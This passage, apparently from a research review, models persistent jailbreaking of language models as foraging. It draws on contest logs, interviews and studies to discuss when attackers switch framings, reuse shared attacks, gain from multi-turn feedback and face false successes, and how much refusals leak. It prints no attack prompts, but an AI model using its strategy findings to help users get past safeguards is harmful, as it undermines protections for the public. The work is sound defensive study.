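The exact value of n doesn't matter much either. With s at 1, any n from 2 to 5 takes within about 5% of the minimum effort. Records of when people leave would therefore be a poor test of whether they choose the best n, though they could show whether people stay longer when switching is harder.

### How far the assumptions hold

The weakest assumption is probably that framings are independent. The model's training and filters are the same for every framing, so if one framing fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Suppose a model is equally likely to be well defended, with no live framings, or poorly defended, with 60% of framings live. The first framing still has a 30% chance of being live. But after a searcher fails three times with each of four framings, the probability that the model is poorly defended falls from 50% to 20%, and the next framing has only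 a 12% chance of being live.

In the independent version of the search model, failed attempts give the searcher no reason to stop. Each new framing is a fresh draw, so the expected number of further attempts stays at 26 no matter how many have failed. Someone who thought the answer was worth 30 attempts at the start should still think so after 200. Real people do stop. They may run out of time or get bored, but they may also reasonably conclude that this language model won't produce the answer. In the correlated version, the whole language model acts as a larger patch, and the searcher eventually gives up on it or tries another.

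The searcher also learns more about a model by spreading attempts across framings. In the same example, the probability that the model is poorly defended is 31% after twelve failures within one framing, but 20% if the twelve are split between four framings. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) reports the same pattern in a more general model. Its forager has to learn what fraction of patches are rich, and its speed of learning depends on how many patches it visits and hardly at all on how long it stays in each. A forager that wants this information should leave even rich patches early, especially when it is new to the area. By analogy, someone new to a model has a reason to leave each framing sooner than the formula implies. The result is theoretical, and it concerns foragers that find food as they go.

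A fixed p also assumes that the searcher doesn't get better at the task. A searcher may learn from one reply how to frame the next prompt better, which would make p rise over the session. The attacker in Dutta and colleagues' model learns in this way. It has a limited number of tokens and scores each possible prompt by its chance of immediate success plus a bonus for what the reply is likely to reveal about the system. An attempt with no chance of success can therefore be worth making for the information, whereas in the one-success model it never is. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the information terms are hard to estimate in real systems, so it would be difficult to tell from a session how large the bonus was.

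A single value of q is too simple as well. If q were the same everywhere, the chance of continued failure in live framings would shrink exponentially with each attempt. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows much more slowly than this with repeated sampling in the ordinary case, as one would expect if some requests or framings are far harder than others. Suppose half of the live framings work 5% of the time and the other half 35% of the time, keeping the average at 20%. The first attempt still has a 6% chance of success, but after five failures the next attempt has a 1.4% chance instead of 2.5%, because the easy framings would mostly have worked by then. With s at 10, the best n drops from 8 to 6 and the expected effort rises from 67 to 86.

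Finally, the formula assumes that the searcher knows p, q and s. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* points out that foragers act on the values they perceive, which are often wrong. In this model, a moderate mistake adds only a few attempts. If s is 1, a searcher who believes that live framings work 5% of the time, when they actually work 20%, will stay for seven failures instead of three. That raises the number of attempts from 26 to about 30.

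### Is this really foraging?

Two older bodies of theory also deal with repeated failure under uncertainty. Bandit models are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payoffs, and each pull may yield a reward and provides some information about that machine.

*Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* (Averbeck, 2015) compares bandit tasks with foraging tasks. In a bandit task, an option the player knows little about gets a bonus in value, because it might turn out to be better and the player could then keep choosing it. In one example, the player has won three of six tries on one option and has never tried the other. Both have an estimated payoff of 50%, but the untried one is the better choice. The bonus grows with the number of choices left. In the foraging tasks Averbeck analyzed, choices don't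 change what the forager is uncertain about, so there is no bonus.

By that criterion, the one-success model is a bandit model, since only the searcher's uncertainty about a framing changes between attempts. It is mathematically close to the problem in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012), in which a player has an endless supply of coins, a fixed fraction of which are more likely to land heads, and wants to identify one of these with as few tosses as possible. Coins are harder to tell apart than framings because even a bad coin sometimes lands heads, whereas a single success shows that a framing isn't dead. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) notes that two earlier algorithms for the coin problem take one coin at a time and never return to a previous one, which is how a forager treats patches.

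Bayesian search theory grew out of searches for lost objects, and in 1968 the US Navy used it to find the sunken submarine Scorpion. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes the standard version. A target lies in one of several boxes. Box j contains it with probability pⱼ, takes time tⱼ to search, and reveals the target with probability qⱼ on each look if the target is there. The best plan is always to look next in the box with the highest value of

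p′ⱼqⱼ / tⱼ

where p′ⱼ is the probability that the target is in box j, updated for all the failed looks so far. This is the chance of success per unit of time, so the rule closely resembles the one for framings.

In search theory, the target is certain to be in one of the boxes, so a failure in one raises the probability of all the others. With two equally likely boxes and a 50% chance of spotting the target in the right one, a failed look at the first box lowers its probability to a third and raises that of the second to two thirds. The searcher should look in the second box next, and if that fails too, the odds are even again. With two independent framings, each 50% likely to be live, a failure in the first also lowers its probability to a third, but the second framing stays at a half. If the same safeguards apply to both, the second falls too. Search theory therefore suits a target that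 certainly exists, such as a ship on the seabed, whereas someone iterating prompts can't be certain that the model has any live framing within reach.

The three approaches overlap mathematically. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) credits Kelly with noticing that the best order for searching boxes is a Gittins index policy, a well-known solution to certain bandit problems. This policy scores each option using only that option's history and always picks the option with the highest score. Perfectly rational searchers facing the same options, costs and information would behave identically whichever theory described them. We can distinguish the theories only where they assume different options or costs, or describe different ways for a person to reach a decision.

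### What would tell them apart

In the one-success model, people should never go back to a framing they have abandoned, as long as new framings are available for the usual effort. An abandoned framing offers less than the average return even if going back takes no effort, and its chances don't recover. In box search the number of boxes is limited, so the searcher goes back to old ones as soon as the others have failed often enough. Frequent revisits would count against the foraging version, unless people went back because they had since learned something that made the old framing more promising.

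Another question is whether the effort of switching affects how long people stay with a framing. The standard bandit and box problems assume that switching takes no effort. Under that assumption, a searcher in the one-success model should leave every framing after a single failure, so persistence makes sense in that model only if switching takes effort. Researchers could give some testers a tool that makes new framings easier to set up, and check whether those testers leave each framing sooner. If they do, that would support the idea that switching effort matters, although a bandit model with a penalty for switching would predict the same result.

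Researchers could also learn from how people respond when several framings fail. If people become more hopeful about the framings they haven't tried, they are treating the search like a hunt for a sunken ship, where ruling out one location makes the others more likely. If they think framings succeed or fail independently, their willingness to try another should stay the same however many have failed. If they think framings fail together, it should decline. It would help to record when people quit altogether, especially if researchers also asked them how likely they thought the next framing was to work.

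Foraging and bandit models also differ in what people compare. In most bandit models of human choice, people estimate and compare the value of every option, whereas in foraging models they compare the current option with a threshold and ignore the details of the others. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 258 people who chose repeatedly between two decks of cards whose odds of winning drifted over time. Of the 254 people with usable data, 118 were significantly more likely to stay with the current deck when its value was higher. Only 11 were significantly less likely to stay when the other deck's value was higher, and three showed both effects. Across five experiments, a foraging model fitted people's choices better than the standard alternatives.

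The players used a threshold even though simulated players picked the better deck more often by comparing the two. This suggests that people think like foragers even in a task that rewards comparison, which gives some support to a foraging account of persistent users. But the decks gave regular rewards, while a jailbreak session may consist of nothing but failures until it ends. The study doesn't show how people behave when they have no successes to learn from.

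Zid and colleagues also found that people switched more when both decks were poor, as someone with a fixed threshold would. A more specific test for language models would compare the same people on a well-defended model and a poorly defended one. The best searcher in the one-success model lowers the threshold when live framings are rare, and so would make about the same number of attempts per framing on both language models. Someone who carried over a fixed threshold from the easier model would abandon each framing on the well-defended one almost at once.

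*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a method for this kind of analysis. An analyst who observes someone searching for a fixed target in several environments can test whether the person's choices are consistent with optimal search, and estimate how much effort each location takes them to search. Applying the method to jailbreak sessions would require records of the same people working on several models, with each attempt assigned to a framing. The method would also need adapting, because it assumes that there is a target to find.

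## How do persistent users behave in practice?

No published dataset appears to sort attempts by framing, so the evidence tests the foraging model only indirectly. It comes from one experiment, a set of interviews, a few smaller studies and the logs of public contests. These sources give a fair idea of how many attempts people make and how often they succeed, but a much poorer idea of what people do after each refusal.

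### Novices and experts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The half who had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 were classed as "novices", and the rest as "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write prompts. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and leave whenever they wanted, and everyone received a $15 gift card.

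Novices often succeeded, although some got nothing but refusals. Experts tended to get more answers, and more detailed ones. Help from ChatGPT made no significant difference (p = 0.12), but with 46 people in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experts asked for the story outright, and all of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made only small changes to the wording, which also failed. In the model's terms, these novices kept trying a framing that could not work. Most experts skipped it, probably because they already knew it would fail. Without a count of attempts per framing, we can't tell whether the novices kept trying it for too long.

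Participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each. They earned nothing extra by persisting, so they weren't continuing for money.

Yu and colleagues told participants to make each attempt in a new conversation, so the experiment can't show how often people would rather rephrase than start afresh. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) has some evidence on this. In its study, 20 people each spent 45 minutes trying to draw harmful replies from a model. They carried out 82 attacks, which averaged 6.7 turns and ranged from 1 to 26. If each attack counts as one framing, that average is the closest measurement of how many attempts people make before moving on from a framing. However, 52 of the 82 attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show when people give up.

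### Why people do it

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included security testers, researchers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

Most of these users attacked the models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the models could do and wanted the public to see the models fail. Some had professional reasons or enjoyed the attention their posts received. All said they meant no harm.

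Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally up to a day if they planned to write about it. Inie and colleagues found "no clear stopping rule" except to stop when the output was good enough. One interviewee described getting "trapped for an hour or two" on something they hadn't really meant to try.

The foraging model treats every attempt as a burden, which seems wrong for people like this. If attempts are fun, they are less of a burden relative to switching, and the model then predicts that users will stay with each framing longer. But devising a new framing may also be fun, which would make the prediction unclear.

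### What the contest logs show

The most detailed logs come from Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. In many of its challenges, players try to extract a secret that a model has been told to protect. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 400 days of activity on 30 challenges.

Gray Swan's Arena is a website where people compete for prize money by breaking AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest there with $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest, in which contestants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page.

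| Source | People | Attempts | Attempts that succeeded | Average attempts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 214,271 | 2.0% | 128 |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | 3.4% | about 900 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% | about 585 |

Averages are misleading because a few people make most of the attempts. On Crucible, the median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, about 18% of the total. In the later Arena contest, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and about 88% of successes, or roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with about 80 attempts and 2.5 successes for each of the others. The most successful participants therefore seem to have won mainly by trying more often rather than by succeeding at a higher rate. This is a rough inference,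 since the top 50 by attempts may not be the same people as the top 50 by successes, and heavy users may have chosen harder targets.

About 41% of Crucible's users never solved a challenge. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest in which 217 of the 504 registered players solved at least one of the 11 challenges. The median player among those 217 solved ten. The other 287 solved none, though some of them may never have tried.

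Many of the rest succeed by persisting. Only 2% of attempts on Crucible succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a public game in which players tried to get a password out of a model, and collected 279,000 attacks. Their paper, *Gandalf the Red*, argues for measuring defenses by session, a series of attempts that ends when the attacker succeeds or quits. The "attacker failure rate" is the share of sessions that end without a success. If one user's work on one Crucible challenge counts as a session, the attacker failure rate there was 51%, even though 98% of individual attempts failed.

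The median time spent on a Crucible challenge was 22 minutes for people who solved it and 42 minutes for those who didn't. The second figure is a rough measure of when people gave up. Mulla and colleagues defined a session more narrowly, ending it whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. These sessions averaged eight attempts when the work was manual. There were about three sessions per user on each challenge, so a break often didn't mean that the person had quit.

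The reported average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, because the total would be almost twice the number of attempts in the dataset. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Users who automate may also be more skilled or more determined, so the difference isn't necessarily due to automation.

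### Living off other people's finds

Once a jailbreak is published, anyone who reads about it can use it without having to search for one. Ecologists who study social foraging describe a similar pattern in animals, in which producers search for food and scroungers watch for others that have found it and join them.

In the earlier example, where switching took little effort, a user searching alone needed the equivalent of about 26 attempts to find one answer. Someone who copies a framing that still works needs about six: one to set it up and five, on average, to get an answer. A hundred people searching separately would need about 2,600, but if one searched and the other 99 copied the framing, they would need about 620 in total. Once the company patches the framing, somebody has to search again.

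Some people search even though they could wait and copy what others find with much less effort. The interviews suggest that searching satisfies their curiosity, is fun and gets them attention online, and that they don't lose these rewards by sharing what they find. One interviewee thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and even professional testers used Twitter to build their collections.

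Companies can also read the prompts that users post. Inie and colleagues describe prompts as fragile because companies constantly update their models, so a prompt that works today may fail tomorrow. A malicious user would therefore have a reason to copy published prompts and keep their own private.

Copying existing jailbreaks may also narrow the search. In the fake news experiment, 41 experts imitated them to some degree, while the novices' prompts were more varied. If a company blocks the well-known framings, many experienced users may lose their best options at once.

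People in contests have less reason to share attacks because they are competing for the same prizes. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that some contestants in the HackAPrompt contest built tools for sharing prompts, but only within their own teams. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest group, apparently used by only one person, contained 63 successful attacks covering 21 scenarios and nine models.

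A shared attack's usefulness depends on which model it first broke. Dziemian and colleagues retested 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest. Depending on the model, these attacks worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. People attacking weakly defended models can therefore reuse attacks that broke strongly defended ones, but the reverse is much harder.

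### Staying, switching and quitting

The model's best-supported prediction is that people stay with a framing longer when switching takes more effort. These studies did not test it, since none varied the effort of switching and measured how long people stayed.

A little evidence on switching between models comes from the later Arena contest, where participants could change models freely. Most models drew between 130 and 160 of the 464 participants, so the average participant tried about four of the 13 models. That seems low given that switching took almost no effort, but many participants made few attempts of any kind. The site hid the models' names, so people couldn't choose by reputation. The data can't be used to measure how often people sent the same prompt again, because Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates.

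The simplest version of the model gives searchers no reason to quit, so people who do must either get bored or take the failure of some framings as a sign that others will fail too. Neither explanation fits easily with Crucible's hardest challenge, which drew 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total, although only 14 of the 311 people who tried it succeeded. A few very persistent users may account for most of those attempts. Contestants also have good reason to believe that a solution exists, so they may persist longer than someone attacking a commercial model.

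The number of attempts people make varies hugely, but it mainly reflects when they abandon the whole search, which depends on how much they want the answer. It is little evidence of how soon they give up on each framing. A person who makes thousands of attempts might still leave each framing after three failures.

### Does foraging theory apply to chatbots at all?

Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, question whether information foraging theory fits even ordinary chatbot use. They think people still weigh effort against value, but they list several ways a chatbot differs from the web. A conversation may be one long patch that changes with every reply, and it has no clear internal boundaries. The same prompt may not return the same answer. Users see only one answer, so they don't know what else they could have received.

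This last difference is the most serious problem for the marginal value theorem. Unlike a web user, who can at least see other links, someone facing a refusal can't see the framings they haven't thought of, so their estimate of what switching would bring may be little more than a guess.

Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour proposed these ideas as hypotheses for an ongoing lab study. Later work has applied the theory without really testing it. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) looked at how blind people get technical help. They often switched between online forums, where useful steps were hard to find among mixed topics, and AI tools, which at first seemed to take less effort. The paper interprets this as people leaving a source when its perceived reward declines. That is plausible, but distrust of the AI's answers could also explain the switching. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour cite earlier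 research that found screen reader users didn't follow scent, so it isn't clear how well the theory describes this group.

### Volunteers are not malicious users

The interviews covered only people who openly share what they find. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

Contestants differ from malicious users in other ways. They can attack a model without risking a ban, and a judge tells them whether they have succeeded. In the later Arena contest, the organizers asked companies to turn off their extra filters, so contestants faced fewer safeguards than ordinary users do. The earlier contest gave prizes for the total number of breaks as well as for speed, which encourages people to collect easy successes. A malicious user may instead need one particular answer, however hard it is to get.

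The rules of an exercise can also determine when people stop. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks. They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks that varied only the instructions and the target model. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The simulated attackers were AI models, so people might respond differently.

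Contestants may also be becoming less typical. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told him that fewer people are now able and willing to take part, because attacking AI agents requires more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The relaunched Arena opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and some challenges for beginners.

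Logs of ordinary conversations avoid some of these problems, but refusals are rare in them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined samples from two large public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in the LMSYS sample and fewer than 1% in the WildChat sample. Users mostly gave feedback on poor answers rather than on refusals, although some praised the model to encourage it to help with harmful tasks.

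## How much do refusals and partial answers tell the searcher?

The one-success model leaves out information scent, the cues in a reply that help a searcher judge whether a framing is worth trying again. A partial answer, for example, may show that the language model will discuss part of a topic. Information theory offers a way to measure these cues.

### Scent in bits

One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. If Z is what the searcher sees in a reply and T is what they want to know, then

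I(Z; T) = average of log₂ [ p(z, t) / (p(z) × p(t)) ]

SNIF-ACT uses the same kind of ratio to score a link word against a goal word. If the reply is independent of T, the ratio is always one and the mutual information is zero.

In the earlier example, a new framing had a 30% chance of being live, and attempts within a live framing worked 20% of the time. The searcher starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the framing is live. An attempt that reveals only success or failure removes 0.11 bits on average, and nearly half of that comes from the 6% chance that it succeeds. A reply that also showed whether the framing was live would remove all 0.88 bits. With s at 1, such replies would let the searcher leave every dead framing after one attempt, and the effort per success would fall from 26 to about 11.

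### A limit on how fast anyone can learn

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to estimate how many attempts an attack needs. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of still being wrong at the end, their bound is

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where N is the number of attempts and I is the most that any one reply can leak about T. If each reply leaks 0.01 bits, getting the error down to 1% takes about 660 attempts. Doubling the leak halves that number. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

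The argument is that an attacker needs a certain amount of information to be nearly sure of T, and N replies can supply at most N × I, even if the attacker chooses each prompt based on all the earlier replies. Kaneko and Baldwin then argue that the sequential probability ratio test, a standard statistical procedure, comes close to this limit. It keeps a running total of how much better the replies fit one value of T than the other, and stops when the total passes a threshold.

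The formula's minimum number of attempts can be too high for yes-or-no questions. The answer to such a question contains at most one bit, so a single reply could reveal it, yet the formula puts the minimum at about seven attempts for a 1% error. The proof sets the information needed for an error rate of ε at log₂(1/ε) bits, which can exceed the attacker's initial uncertainty. When each reply leaks only a small fraction of a bit, the number of attempts does grow as the formula predicts, up to a constant factor. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for guaranteeing that an attack will take a certain number of attempts.

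The bound also assumes that T stays fixed and that the replies are independent given T. These assumptions fit a question such as whether a framing is live, provided each attempt starts a new conversation, because earlier replies influence later ones within a conversation. The sequential test also requires knowing how likely each kind of reply is under each value of T, which a real searcher would have to guess.

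A more basic problem is that the bound concerns learning, but a jailbreaker wants the model to produce a harmful answer. Knowing for certain that a framing won't work doesn't provide that answer.

### What different signals are worth

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the idea on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. Their programs tried to get harmful answers, extract a system's hidden instructions, or recover text that a model was meant to have forgotten. Each program could make up to 2,000 attempts.

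| What the attacker could see | Attempts needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| Answer text | 1,000 |
| Answer text and the probability of each token | 100 |
| Answer text and the model's reasoning | A few dozen |

For programs that adapted to the replies, doubling the estimated leak roughly halved the number of attempts. On a logarithmic plot of attempts against leakage, the theory predicts a slope of −1, and the averages for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. Programs that kept rephrasing without looking at the replies needed far more attempts. Because they didn't use the leaked information, a larger leak did not consistently reduce their attempts, and their slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26.

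These numbers may not apply to people using current products. The models are old, and a person could read a model's reasoning but would struggle to use thousands of token probabilities. In the jailbreak task, Kaneko and Baldwin counted a reply as a success whenever a moderation filter flagged it as harmful, whether or not it answered the request.

A single figure for how much each reply leaks can also miss what replies reveal in combination. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) studied a related problem, finding an input that triggers hidden behavior in an image classifier. They built two families of classifiers with identical attack success rates and, for every query, identical distributions of replies. With H possible classifiers in a family, the best attack needed on the order of log H queries for one family and H for the other, or roughly ten queries versus a thousand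 if H is 1,000. The gap is like that between guessing-game questions that each rule out half the remaining candidates and questions that rule out one at a time. Someone who measured only individual replies couldn't tell the two families apart.

### Designing a system that reveals little

If replies help attackers, a defender could aim to limit what they learn as well as how often they succeed. Dutta and colleagues propose choosing the design d that minimizes

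P(break) + λ₁ × I(Ξ; Z₁, …, Z_T) + λ₂ × cost(d)

against the worst attacker who has a fixed budget of tokens. Ξ stands for whatever the attacker doesn't know and could exploit, such as which filters fail under pressure, and Z₁ to Z_T are the signals they see during the session. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the defender cares about leakage and expense. The design must also remain useful enough to ordinary users.

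Dutta and colleagues also suggest reporting how much information leaks per thousand tokens. If a defender could keep that rate below a ceiling, limiting tokens would also limit the total an attacker could learn.

A developer can reduce the leak by drawing every refusal from the same fixed set of texts, so that the wording doesn't depend on anything the attacker wants to know. Length, formatting and response time would also have to be uninformative. But the attacker still sees that the model refused. In the example above, the outcome of an attempt alone gave the attacker 0.11 bits of information. Rewording refusals can't remove that information; hiding or falsifying the outcome would be a different kind of defense.

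The proposal is hard to put into practice because nobody can observe Ξ. The defender has to decide which unknowns matter, and an attacker may benefit from one the defender didn't think of. Dutta and colleagues suggest approximating the information with substitute models and simulation. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated theirs by training a neural network, but their methods give lower bounds on the leak, and a defender needs an upper bound. The objective is useful for thinking about designs, but nobody yet has a good way to certify that a system meets it.

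### Does feedback help in practice?

The networking company Cisco has published the broadest comparison of single-prompt attacks with attacks in which the attacker can adapt to the model's replies over several exchanges. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The models ran without the filters that a finished product might add.

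| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The first four rows don't separate the value of feedback from the value of extra chances, because an attacker with more turns gets more of both. Five independent tries at 2.19% would succeed at least once 10.5% of the time, which is close to the multi-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.4, about ten independent tries would match the multi-turn figure. A modest number of extra chances could therefore account for the whole increase on these two models, even if the attackers learned nothing from the replies.

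The results for the Amazon models show that the single-turn and multi-turn tests also differed in their prompts. Extra chances can't make the same attack less likely to succeed, so the single prompts must have included some that worked unusually well on these models and had no equivalent in the conversations. Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Conley and Chang describe their comparison as "comparative rather than causal". It is good evidence that a single-turn score can't replace a multi-turn one, but weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

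In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of chances matters by running five automated multi-turn methods with up to 50 exchanges each, then with at most ten and no fresh starts. One method's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another's barely changed. Under the tighter limits and a stricter standard for success, the two methods that wrote each prompt after seeing the previous reply did better on all four models tested than the three that planned their prompts in advance. This suggests that seeing the replies helps, although the methods also differed in other ways.

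A better test keeps the attacker and the number of tries the same and removes only the feedback. *CoER* (2026) did this with an attacking model that planted instructions in material an AI agent would read, with at most three tries per task. The attacker succeeded in about 39% of 1,187 tasks with full feedback and 30% with none. When it received feedback from unrelated tasks instead of its own, its success rate was less than three points lower than with full feedback. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on feedback about the current task. The attacker may have learned something general about the agent from the other tasks, or it may work better when given some history, as it presumably was in training.

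In *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), an automated attacker that remembered its rejected turns succeeded within five tries 48.3% of the time, versus 36.1% for one that forgot them. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports that a target model can accurately diagnose why an attack on it failed, so even a failed attempt could be informative. However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that drawing more replies produced harmful answers more efficiently than one method that used the same amount of computing to improve its prompts.

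The benefit also seems to depend on the target. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared a one-shot attack with an automated search that used the model's replies. The one-shot attack succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5, and the search succeeded 5.02% of the time. Against Fable 5.1, the figures were 7.63% and 8.75%. The search had more tries, so the gap on Fable 5 doesn't show the effect of feedback alone. On Fable 5.1, feedback and extra tries together added only about one percentage point.

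Feedback probably helps automated attackers. The gain was roughly ten percentage points in the two tests that come closest to isolating its effect, but these results are too limited to support a single estimate. Nobody seems to have run such a test on people.

### More information, less food

A searcher who tries to learn as much as possible may do worse than one who tries to succeed. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2018) solved an example exactly in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*. In their model, a creature searches a ring of locations for a food source. At each step, the source moves one place left or right, each with probability x, or stays where it is. The creature can jump to any location, and on landing it learns its distance from the source but not the direction.

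Suppose the creature knows where the food source is now. For the values of x in the study, between a quarter and a third, the source is most likely to stay where it is. If the creature goes there and the source has moved, it learns that the source is one step away, but not on which side. If it lands one step to the right instead, the source will be zero, one or two steps away, and each distance corresponds to exactly one location. A creature that wants the most information therefore always lands next to the source's most likely location. It always knows where the source is, but reaches it only when the source happens to move to where the creature has landed.

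A second creature always goes to the likeliest spot. A hybrid does so only when it knows where the source is, and otherwise seeks information. The formulas in the study give the share of time each spends on the food:

| Chance that the source steps each way (x) | Information seeker | Likeliest spot | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 35% | 36% |
| 30% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| 33% | 33% | 31% | 27% |

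The information seeker always has the most information, but it gets the most food only when the source is most unpredictable. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that information and food gained have no simple relationship.

The same conflict arises in the one-success model. Once a framing has worked, the searcher knows it is live, so another attempt within it adds no information on that point but has a 20% chance of success. An attempt in a new framing yields 0.11 bits and has a 6% chance of success. A searcher who wants another answer but always chooses the more informative attempt would abandon a framing that works. Dutta and colleagues more sensibly treat information as worth gathering only if the expected improvement in the eventual decision outweighs the effort of gathering it. A count of leaked bits may therefore overstate the danger, because some of them wouldn't change what the attacker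 does.

### False scent

Some replies look like success but are useless, though ordinary partial answers can still be a good sign. Suppose half the compliant answers from a live framing are useless, and the searcher can tell which. With s at 1, the expected effort rises only from 26 to about 31, because even a useless answer shows that the framing gets past the safeguards. A reply is a false scent when it comes from a framing that will never produce anything useful. A searcher who trusts it will either stay with that framing too long or stop with a worthless answer.

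*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes several kinds of false success, including irrelevant answers, incoherent text, and instructions that are wrong or impossible to carry out. Surface cues don't identify them reliably. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply can avoid refusing without helping, that toxic language may not answer the question, and that a harmful answer can be written in neutral language.

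Automated searchers can be misled by false positives because they usually rely on another model to judge each reply. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used 500 hand-labeled answers from a small Qwen model to check two automated judges, Granite and HarmBench. Only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest prompts, just 2 of the 97 labeled answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. A program that stopped at Granite's first flag would usually stop without having found a harmful answer. But HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%, so a program relying on HarmBench would miss many harmful answers.

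False positives also inflate published success rates. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, one method's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 20.8%, and another's from 71.1% to 12.0%. Requiring unanimity may have excluded some genuine successes, but drops this large suggest that many of the original successes were doubtful.

False scent is most likely to mislead a malicious novice, since someone who could recognize a wrong answer would have less need to ask.

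That protection may be weakening. Researchers call the quality a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier estimates of this loss that range from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack, and finds that it shrinks substantially as models become more capable. A compliant answer from a stronger model is therefore more likely to be useful.

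## How does the chance of success grow with the number of attempts?

The simplest searcher to analyze learns nothing from the replies and never gives up. Each attempt is then an independent draw, so the chance of at least one success depends only on the number of attempts. An effort curve plots that chance against the number of attempts made, or the hours or money spent.

### From one request to many

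Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the effort curve for that request is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% chance of success per attempt (p = 1%). The chance of at least one success is then about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, although the model is as well defended at the last attempt as at the first. Each attempt multiplies the probability that every attempt has failed by 0.99, so that probability falls exponentially.

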